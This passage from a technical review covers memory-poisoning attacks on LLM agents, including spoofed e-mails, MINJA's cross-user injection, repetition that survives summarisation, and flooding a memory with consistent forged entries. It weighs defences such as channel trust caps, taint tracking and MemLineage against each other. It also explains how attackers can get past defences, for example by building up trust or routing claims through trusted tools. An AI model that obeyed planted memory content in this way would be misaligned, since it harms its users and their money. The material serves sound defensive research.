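In later conversations on a related subject, the assistants retrieved the false memory 90% to 98% of the time. When they did, it influenced the conversation or task 42% to 89% of the time. On unrelated subjects, the assistants retrieved it at most 18% of the time. Across all steps combined, the first group of false memories affected 41% to 74% of related conversations, and the second group affected 3% to 66% of related tasks.

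### E-mails and calendar invitations

In *When Agents Remember Too Much*, Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026) attacked an office assistant through its e-mail and calendar. In one example, the attacker sends a message claiming that a colleague's e-mail address has changed. The assistant stores the new address, and when the user next asks it to write to the colleague, it sends the e-mail to the attacker.

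They tested 16 such scenarios on five memory systems (A-MEM, ExpeL, Letta, Mem0 and MemoryOS) with four models. Each memory already contained records from a simulated working week. On average, the assistants stored the false information about 98% of the time and acted on it about 60% of the time. ExpeL was the least vulnerable, probably because it stores past actions as examples to learn from instead of facts to rely on.

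How much an estimator helps here depends on whether the memory records the sender or only the tool. If only one source reports on a fact and all values are equally likely beforehand, the probability that its claim is true equals its estimated accuracy. With the smoothing used earlier, a calendar with 200 correct entries has an estimated accuracy of 201/202, so the assistant would be 99.5% confident in a false address from a calendar invitation. If it recorded the unknown sender as the source instead, its confidence would be 50%, which is a good reason to ask the user.

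Recording the sender helps less against insiders. Torres and colleagues also consider attacks by employees, contractors and suppliers, who may have long records of correct claims and know enough about current projects to write a convincing message.

### Other users of a shared memory

*Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2025) showed that one user of an agent can poison its memory for another. The agents store each request, with the reasoning that answered it, in a memory shared by all users, and retrieve similar requests as examples for new ones. In the attack, called MINJA, an attacker sends requests that lead the agent to write false reasoning into its own records, for example that one patient's data is now under another patient's number. When another user asks about the first patient, the agent may retrieve these records and return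 the wrong prescriptions.

The researchers tested agents for online shopping, medical records and general questions, running on GPT-4 or GPT-4o. On average, the attacker got false records into memory 98.2% of the time and changed the agent's reasoning on another user's request 76.8% of the time. An estimator would probably attribute these records to the agent, because the agent wrote them. User feedback determines which records the agent keeps, so an attacker could also approve the false ones.

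MINJA succeeds much less often when the memory already contains relevant honest records. Sunil, Sinha and colleagues repeated the attack on a medical agent in *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026). With an empty memory, it succeeded 62% of the time with GPT-4o-mini and 53% with Llama 3.1 8B. With six honest records in memory, two of them about the targeted patient, the success rates fell to 6.67% and 0%. This was a small test with a single pair of patients, but a hospital's memory would contain many more than six honest records.

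The agent retrieved only the three records whose wording was closest to the request. The honest records helped by taking places that false ones would otherwise have had, not by exposing a contradiction. When the agent retrieved ten records, the attack success rates rose again, to 38% and 27%. This protection therefore gets weaker as the agent reads more records, whereas truth discovery benefits from having more.

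Sunil and colleagues also tried a defence that gave each new record a trust score before storing it. The score came mainly from a language model's judgement of the record and checks for suspicious patterns, so it measured how sound the record looked rather than how often its source had been right. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, the defence gave 82 of 151 records a perfect score, and 54 of those were malicious. With GPT-4o-mini, it rejected every record, including honest ones.

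### The agent's own summaries

Dash and colleagues distinguish four ways an agent writes to its memory. It can follow an explicit command to remember something, or a standing instruction to save whatever seems useful. It can also condense a long conversation into a summary, or turn a completed task into a procedure for later use.

When a model condenses a conversation, it reads the user's messages, web pages and tool outputs as one text and cannot reliably tell which source supplied what. This happens even without an attacker, but an attacker can exploit it by repeating a claim in the same or different words. The model treats repetition as a sign of importance and keeps the claim. In tests of two agents, the attack worked 45% of the time on OpenClaw and 85% on HERMES.

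Some systems use a separate program to manage memory. In the version that Pulipaka and colleagues tested, the memory manager received the user's question and the assistant's reply but not the document. A false claim could therefore reach memory only if it first affected the reply. The manager then received the claim in the assistant's own words and could hardly record the document as its source. Having to pass through the reply made the attack less successful but didn't stop it. The manager stored between 14% and 86% of the false memories about preferences, beliefs and background, depending on which model wrote the reply.

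### Storing a false memory and acting on it

A stored falsehood does no harm until it affects what the agent does, so the main studies measure storage and later influence separately. Dash and colleagues built a benchmark of 3,240 cases and used it to test two agents, OpenClaw and HERMES, both running on GPT-OSS-120B. OpenClaw stored the false content in 34% of cases on average, and 17% of those entries affected a later session. For HERMES, the figures were 67% and 65%. Multiplying the two rates for each type of attack and averaging the results gives an overall success rate of about 5% for OpenClaw and 43% for HERMES.

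HERMES saves more memories than OpenClaw and puts its memory into the prompt at the start of every session, whereas OpenClaw reads its memory only when the model decides to search it. The difference in what they saved was largest for plausible false facts that came without a command to remember them, which OpenClaw stored in 8% of cases and HERMES in 65%. These facts most resemble the claims that truth discovery has to judge. The study used only one model and did not cover memories shared by several users.

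Leong (2026) compared 29 hosted models in *Injection-Execution Dissociation* and also found that a model can store a false rule without acting on it. Some models that stored the rule did nothing harmful when the user asked only for a draft e-mail, but sometimes followed the rule when asked to send one. If a model takes no harmful action in a test, the reason may therefore be the task more than the model's resistance.

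*MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) compares memory systems over longer periods, using 155 series of tasks in office work, travel, banking and team chat. An attacker adds text to one tool result, and the agent then continues with its ordinary tasks. The table shows results for 93 series that each stay within one type of work, with GPT-5.6 Luna as the model. For the improved attack in the last column, another language model rewrote the attacker's text after trial runs.

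| Memory system | Attack stored | Retrieved in later tasks | Later tasks affected | Later tasks affected by improved attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 99% | 90% | 21% | 44% |
| Graphiti | 98% | 33% | 8% | 9% |
| Letta | 99% | 65% | 15% | 46% |
| Mem0 | 61% | 57% | 8% | 21% |
| Memora | 98% | 86% | 20% | 30% |

Four of the systems stored the attack almost every time, so most of the differences arose after storage. Graphiti, for example, can store an episode in full but retrieve only short facts extracted from it, which may leave out the attacker's text. Mem0 more often lost the text while extracting facts for storage.

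As in the medical test, a fuller memory weakened the attack. In series that mixed all four types of work and began with about 50 harmless conversations, the attack affected at most 5.3% of later tasks, and none with Letta. But even a low rate adds up over a series, and with Memora the attack affected at least one later task in 45% of these series.

### When no source disagrees

One false entry can also produce others that support it, because an agent that acts on a false memory may record what it did, and that record repeats the falsehood. In MemoryDojo's single-domain tests with the original attack, the agent retrieved such later entries in 18% to 40% of the sessions where it retrieved any of the false information. Truth discovery would count these entries as agreement between records unless it traced them to their parent record, as CAMA does.

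Many of the attacks contradict nothing else in the agent's memory. An invented preference, a new rule about whom to copy into e-mails or a false sign-in page for the office network may be the only entry on its subject. Truth discovery counts uncontested claims as correct, so a new sender can raise its estimated accuracy from 50% to 91% (10/11) by making nine harmless, uncontested claims before the attack.

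When an attacker enters false information under a trusted name, an accurate estimate of the source's reliability may still be misleading. If one of a calendar's 200 entries is a false invitation, the calendar is right 99.5% of the time. But the attacker chose which entry to falsify, so the calendar's average accuracy is a poor guide to that entry.

Cross-checking could catch some attacks. The false e-mail address conflicts with the one in the colleague's earlier messages and perhaps in the company directory. But the attacker presents the false address as a change, so an agent that keeps the newest value will accept it. A method that estimates when facts change would assign the claim a lower probability if the directory, which usually shows changes within a day, still listed the old address after a week.

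The attack on patient records can also be checked against the hospital's database, which still holds the first patient's data under the original number. Sunil and colleagues suggest checking any such redirection against a database that users cannot alter, which would give the agent a fixed reference. Repetition is easy to discount if all the copies are in one document or come from one sender, but harder if the attacker spreads them across several apparently unrelated sources.

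Torres and colleagues argue that an existing defence based on consensus between memories does not suit memories that store facts, because it compares lines of reasoning. Truth discovery avoids this problem by comparing values. But if the memory contains an invented user preference, the user is usually the only independent source, so the agent would have to ask them.

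## Which defences limit the damage a trusted channel can do?

An agent can judge a claim by its wording, by how often its source has agreed with others, or by its origin. An attacker who writes the text controls its wording. A record of agreement is harder to fake, but an attacker can build one by stating easy facts, or use a trusted source's record by getting a claim stored under that source's name. To fake the origin, the attacker must break into a better protected channel or find a trusted tool that will pass the claim on.

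In *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?*, Singh (2026) tested trust based on wording and trust based on origin in the same memory system, Nous.

### Reading reliability from wording

Nous stores a probability for each possible value of a fact, for example 87% that a person works for one company, 8% for another and 5% for "unknown". When a claim with reliability r arrives, Nous multiplies the probability of the claimed value by r and the probability of each other value by (1 − r) ÷ (K − 1), where K is the number of values. It then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. This is the E-step of the one-accuracy model, applied to one claim at a time.

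On LoCoMo, the set of questions about long conversations, this updating did not improve results. Singh used 385 questions and had a language model mark the answers. Nous scored 69.6% with its normal updates and 72.5% when it kept the newest value. A stricter measure, based on shared words, gave 36.8% and 36.3% respectively. The questions rarely involved conflicting claims, and Nous gave every claim the same reliability, so it mostly followed recent or repeated values. LoCoMo scores also depend heavily on how the answers are marked. On the full set of questions, the same answers averaged 60.0% from the language model and 32.5% by shared words.

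Singh then had a language model estimate each claim's reliability from its wording. "I think" lowered the estimate and "confirmed" raised it. The new test had 60 invented scenarios in which a fact changed or someone misstated it. The table shows how often each method gave the current value.

| Scenario | Nous with reliability from wording | Newest value | Most frequent value | Language model reading every statement |
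|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable value, some false claims | 100% | 42% | 100% | 75% |
| Reliable and unreliable claims conflict | 100% | 25% | 0% | 83% |
| Clear change | 100% | 100% | 83% | 100% |
| Recent change | 100% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Misleading confidence | 0% | 42% | 50% | 17% |

Over the first four rows, Nous averaged 100%, compared with 67% for the newest value and 90% for the language model. But Singh wrote those scenarios so that confident statements tended to be true and hedged ones false, and reversed the pattern in the last row. The test therefore shows that the updates work when the reliabilities are right, but not how well people's confidence predicts their accuracy.

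An attacker has no reason to hedge. Singh wrote false claims in an authoritative style, for example that a database had moved to MongoDB and that somebody had verified this. These claims received an average reliability of 0.96, compared with 0.25 for hedged versions. The figures show why text that an attacker can write is a poor basis for trust, but they don't measure how often a deployed defence would fail, because Singh wrote both the attack and the scoring system.

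Detectors that scan text for signs of an attack have a similar weakness. Dash and colleagues tested four designed for prompt injection. The best one caught 84% of the attacks that used commands or repetition, but only 43% of those that looked like ordinary facts, past experiences or procedures. Retraining the detectors on memory poisoning raised the best result for the second group to 47%.

### Comparing memories with one another

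*A-MemGuard* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a defence that looks for disagreement between memories instead of suspicious wording. The agent retrieves several memories for a task, four in the main tests. A language model explains how each memory would lead to an answer, and the system reduces each explanation to a chain of entities and relations. It then discards memories whose chains differ too much from the others. The system also saves the rejected chains as "lessons", and the agent revises a later plan if it resembles one of them.

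Wei and colleagues tested A-MemGuard on an agent for medical records, using an attack that plants records which a trigger phrase later retrieves. The attack succeeded every time without a defence and 6% to 36% of the time with A-MemGuard, depending on the model and the retrieval method. On a general question-answering agent with GPT-4o-mini, A-MemGuard reduced the success rate of an attack like MINJA from 67% to 26%.

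The defence worked better when the agent retrieved more memories. In one version of the medical test, retrieving eight memories instead of four reduced the attack success rate from 36% to 4%. When Sunil and colleagues re-examined the MINJA attack, retrieving more memories helped the attacker, but their agent did not compare the memories with one another.

The defence adds work because the agent must reason separately about each memory. On harmless medical questions, accuracy fell by 1.5 to 11.7 percentage points in three of four set-ups and rose by 1.3 points in the other.

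A-MemGuard relies on most memories being honest. *Your Agent's Memories Are Not Its Own* (2026) reports that it fails when an attacker floods the memory with consistent forged entries, because these become the consensus. A-MemGuard also has difficulty with a memory that has no others to compare it with. The adapted version tested in *MemForm* (2026) skips the comparison when only one record is available. Truth discovery fails in the same two situations.

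### Capping trust by channel

Singh's second approach gives each channel a maximum reliability:

r = the smaller of the channel's level and the reliability suggested by the wording

A hedge can still lower a claim's reliability, but confident wording can't raise it above the channel's level. In a simulation, four reports from a trusted channel established a true value, and an attacker then sent false reports through a channel with a level of 0.2. The table shows how often the false value won in 400 trials.

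| Method | 1 false report | 3 | 10 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newest value | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Majority of reports | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Reliability from wording | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Capped by channel | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

When Singh gave the attacker's channel the same level as the trusted one, the attack succeeded every time. The protection therefore comes from the levels, not from the Bayesian updates. Singh supplied the levels, and Nous did not learn or check them. Singh also tried the cap in a small coding assistant working on one set of program files, with the same result. Neither test involved a deployed system or a real attacker.

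Security guidance also favours judging memories by their origin. The non-profit Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP) lists memory and context poisoning among the ten main risks for AI agents. Its *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface* (2026) describes the core issue as an agent carrying untrusted input forward. Singh notes that OWASP recommends tracking provenance. *OWASP ASI06*, a summary by the security company PointGuard AI, also lists checks when the agent writes to memory, separate memories for different users, gradual removal of unverified entries, and human review before an agent uses a high-risk memory. Developers would still have to decide how much to trust each channel.

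Anthropic's constitution for Claude applies a similar principle to instructions. If a user's message contains text attributed to Anthropic or to the business that runs the service, and nothing verifies the attribution, Claude should trust the text no more than it would trust a user. Claude can be less wary of text that would make its behaviour more cautious. When Claude directs other copies of itself, it should treat what they send back as information, not as instructions.

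The same principle would work for facts. An unverified e-mail warning that an account number is fraudulent could be enough reason for the assistant to pause a payment, but not to change the number. The constitution doesn't set levels of trust for particular channels. Anthropic mentions that more specific guidelines might cover how to weight search results of differing reliability.

### The arithmetic of a cap

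Suppose a fact has two possible values that start out equally likely. A report with reliability r adds a log-odds weight of ln( r / (1 − r) ) to the total for the value it supports. At r = 0.9, each report adds 2.20, so four true reports add 8.79. At r = 0.5, a report adds nothing, however often the attacker repeats it. At r = 0.2, each report adds −1.39, so 50 false reports lower the total for the value they support by about 69.

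Just above 0.5, repetition starts to work. At 0.55 each report adds 0.20, so 44 false reports outweigh the four true ones. This fits Singh's finding that the cap held against any number of reports at levels up to 0.5 but failed above about 0.55. (The true reports in Singh's flood test probably had less weight than in this example. One false report at 0.96 adds 3.18, which beats four true ones only if each of those is below about 0.69.)

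Levels below 0.5 create another weakness, which Singh didn't test. If reports from a weak channel count against what they support, an attacker can discredit the truth by reporting it through that channel. At a level of 0.2, seven reports of the true value subtract 9.70, which is more than the 8.79 from the four trusted reports, so the agent would believe the false value. Setting negative weights to zero prevents this and still makes a flood of false reports useless.

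The turning point is lower when there are more than two possible values. Each report adds ln((K − 1) × r / (1 − r)) to the claimed value's lead over every other value, which is positive whenever r is above 1/K. With ten possible values, a report with r = 0.2 adds 0.81 and one with r = 0.9 adds 4.39, so 22 false reports at 0.2 would outweigh four true ones at 0.9. Nous adds each new value it receives to its list, so an attacker might lower the turning point by first reporting several invented values. An agent can avoid this by counting each source only once per fact.

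The cap affects honest sources the same way. Suppose a website correctly reports that the supplier's contact has changed, but web pages have a level of 0.3. Each report then multiplies the odds of the correct name by 0.3/0.7 = 0.43, so the agent becomes less likely to believe it. The agent can't tell this case from an attack, because in both a weak channel contradicts a strong one. When Singh sent true corrections through a channel with a level of 0.3, accuracy fell from 100% to 54% on average. It fell to 21% in scenarios with many false claims, but only to 88% in those with few conflicts. Setting negative weights to zero would stop the corrections from counting against the truth, but the agent would still ignore them.

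### Carrying distrust along with a claim

A cap fails if a false claim can change channels. When Singh passed the false text through a tool that the agent trusted, the claim received the tool's high trust level and the attack succeeded every time. The attack never succeeded if the claim kept the trust level of its original source. Taint tracking means carrying that level through every copy, summary and tool that handles the claim. Singh simulated the result of taint tracking but did not build a taint-tracking system.

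*MemLineage* (Ouyang and Hou, 2026) describes a defence for agent memory. Every record has a digital signature that shows who wrote it and a list of the earlier records it came from. A signature alone is not enough, because an agent that summarises a malicious web page signs the summary itself, so MemLineage also gives each record one of four labels, from trusted to external. A new record takes the least trusted label among the earlier records that influenced it strongly enough.

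The simplest way to measure that influence is to treat every record in the model's context as a full influence. This misses little but labels too much, since a summary of ten honest messages and one web page inherits the web page's label. Alternatively, a second language model can score each record's influence from 0 to 1, and the output inherits a record's label only if its score is above a threshold.

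MemLineage uses the labels when the agent is about to do something sensitive, such as sending money. A rule sets which kinds of source may supply each detail of the action. For example, a rule might allow the account number for a payment to come from a trusted source's invoice but not from a web page. If the number comes from an unauthorised source, the system can refuse the payment, ask the user or substitute the number from a trusted record.

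Ouyang and Hou ran three scripted attacks. All three succeeded without a defence and two succeeded against signatures alone, but none succeeded against MemLineage. They also tried live models, which summarised an untrusted document in one session and used the summary in another. Without a defence, GPT-5.3-Codex took the harmful action in 5 of 20 trials, and with MemLineage it never did. With so few trials, the true rate with MemLineage could still be as high as 16%.

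Checking each detail separately lets the agent do more useful work than blocking every sensitive action that involves untrusted text. In a scripted test with 13 useful actions that mixed trusted and untrusted information, blocking on any untrusted text stopped all 13. Checking the details let the agent complete nine and still rejected all the attacker's values. Checking signatures and labels took less than a millisecond, but scoring influences with a second model requires an extra model call for each record.

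The labels can still get lost in three ways, which Ouyang and Hou demonstrate:

- The agent writes a new record without listing the untrusted one it came from.
- The untrusted record's influence score falls below the threshold. A score of 0.2 is too low if the threshold is 0.3.
- A claim passes through many summaries. If the first influence score is 0.9 and each later one is 30% lower, the fifth is 0.22, which also falls below the threshold.

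In all three cases, MemLineage treats the new record as trusted by default. A stricter setting refuses sensitive actions based on records with no listed origin. It stopped the attack that left out the origin, but also blocked a legitimate reminder the user had written directly.

MemLineage controls what the agent does but leaves untrusted records available for ordinary questions, so an assistant using it could still give its user the wrong opening day for the trade fair. Its list of origins is the part that is useful for truth discovery. If a false claim from a website enters memory through a summary, the estimator can count it against the website instead of the agent.

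### Learning within a ceiling

Fixed trust levels ignore the difference between careful and careless sources on the same channel, while learned reliability lets a patient attacker build up trust. An agent could combine the two by estimating each source's accuracy from its claims and capping that estimate according to who can write to the channel. The cap limits the harm a dishonest writer can do, and the estimate accounts for honest mistakes.

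This requires only a small change to EM. Gao and Zhou already recommend keeping every estimated accuracy away from 0 and 1, and the agent would use a separate upper limit for each channel.

Suppose mail from unknown addresses has an estimated-accuracy ceiling of 0.7. Without it, a disguised attacker whose claims have earned an estimated accuracy of 0.99 would have a weight of 4.60 on yes/no facts, enough to outvote three honest channels that are each right 80% of the time. The ceiling cuts that weight to 0.85, so the attacker needs five such addresses to outvote the same channels. An attacker who gets a claim stored under the user's name avoids the ceiling, so the agent also needs taint tracking.

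The main drawback is that good outside sources lose influence. The trade fair's organiser may be right 99% of the time about its own fair, but an e-mail from an unrecognised address would count as only 70% reliable. If a user with a reliability of 0.95 misremembers the opening day, the user's claim outweighs the organiser's by 2.94 to 0.85 in log-odds. A developer could set a higher cap for a verified organiser on questions about its own event, but somebody would have to verify the address and define those questions. Singh's experiment combined a fixed cap with reliability estimated from wording. Combining a cap with a learned estimate instead remains untested.

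### Checks an attacker can't avoid

Anchors make it harder for an attacker to raise its reliability estimate by agreeing with popular values, because the agent checks the attacker's claims against known answers. But if the agent checks only meeting times, the attacker can tell the truth about meetings and lie about payments.

The agent could instead pick claims at random to check after it has stored them, so that an attacker can't predict which ones. This works well against sources that lie often. If one claim in ten is false, 29 random checks have a 95% chance of finding at least one false claim. But random checks are likely to miss a single targeted lie. If one of a channel's 200 claims is false, checking 20 at random finds it only 10% of the time.

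An agent should therefore also check every claim that could cause serious harm if false, such as a new account number. The attacker can predict this check but can't avoid it, because only a lie about that fact is useful. The check must use a route that the attacker doesn't control. Calling the supplier on a telephone number the company already had is probably enough, but replying to the e-mail that announced the new account number isn't.

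An agent can save time by storing the results of checks. *MemGuard* (2026), a different system from A-MemGuard, attaches to each memory the results of checks on the agent's past work, and uses them to decide which memories to retrieve, merge or retire. On WebArena, a set of tasks on websites, its completion rate was 5.3 to 7.9 percentage points higher than that of the best earlier memory system in the comparison. These tests measured usefulness, so they don't show how well stored checks resist an attacker.

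### Limiting the weight of one source

Setting the same maximum weight for every source would also reduce the damage from a trusted channel whose record no longer reflects its behaviour. If the maximum is 2.20, which corresponds to 90% accuracy, a channel that used to have a weight of 4.60 can no longer outvote two honest channels with 1.39 each. The limit also helps if someone takes over an honest account, because it doesn't depend on the agent noticing the takeover.

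The same limit can make the agent wrong when nobody is attacking. Suppose a calendar is right 99% of the time and two colleagues are each right 80% of the time. On a yes/no question, the calendar gives the right answer and both colleagues independently give the wrong one. Without a limit, the agent sides with the calendar, whose weight of 4.60 exceeds the colleagues' combined 2.77. The limit cuts the calendar's weight to 2.20, so the agent accepts the wrong answer.

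An attacker can also divide the work among several accounts, and Fang and colleagues' defences showed that limiting individual influence is not enough against many attackers. The agent should therefore limit the total weight of related sources, using the effective number of votes as a guide. *MemShield*, by Deshmukh and Das, looks for such groups in the metadata of retrieved memories, where coordinated attacks leave traces that content-based defences miss.

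### Checking again before acting, or not answering

None of these limits prevents a false claim from being the only one on its subject. An agent can still avoid acting on it by making a fresh check when a mistake would be expensive. A simple rule is to check if

probability that the claim is false × loss if it is false > cost of checking

Suppose the assistant is 99.5% confident in an account number and is about to pay £10,000. The expected loss is £50, so a phone call that costs £5 of somebody's time is worthwhile. For a refundable £40 train ticket, the expected loss is at most 20 pence, so the assistant should book it without calling.

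This calculation is too optimistic under attack, because the attacker chooses which claim to falsify. The assistant should therefore check before making payments, changes of address and other changes that are hard to reverse, regardless of its confidence. One way is to ask the user, which is an option in MemLineage. This means more interruptions, and a user who gets too many requests may start approving them without looking.

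If no check is available, the agent can abstain by declining to answer or saying that the evidence is insufficient. Abstention works well with a ceiling on source reliability. A lone claim from an unknown address would win any vote because it has no rival, but with a ceiling of 0.7 the agent can be at most 70% confident in it if the two possible answers started out equally likely. An agent that requires 90% confidence would ask its user. This could stop many of the attacks that contradict nothing else in memory, provided the agent records the real source.

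Abstention lets an attacker disrupt an agent without changing which answer it favours. Suppose the user, with a reliability of 0.95, has answered a yes/no question, and an attacker sends the opposite answer from three addresses, each with its reliability capped at 0.7. The user's answer still wins, by 2.94 to 2.54, but the agent's confidence in it falls from 95% to 60%. If the agent requires 90%, it must ask the user again. Yang, Schonlau and Sucholutsky tested skipping uncertain questions, but not with attackers trying to create uncertainty.
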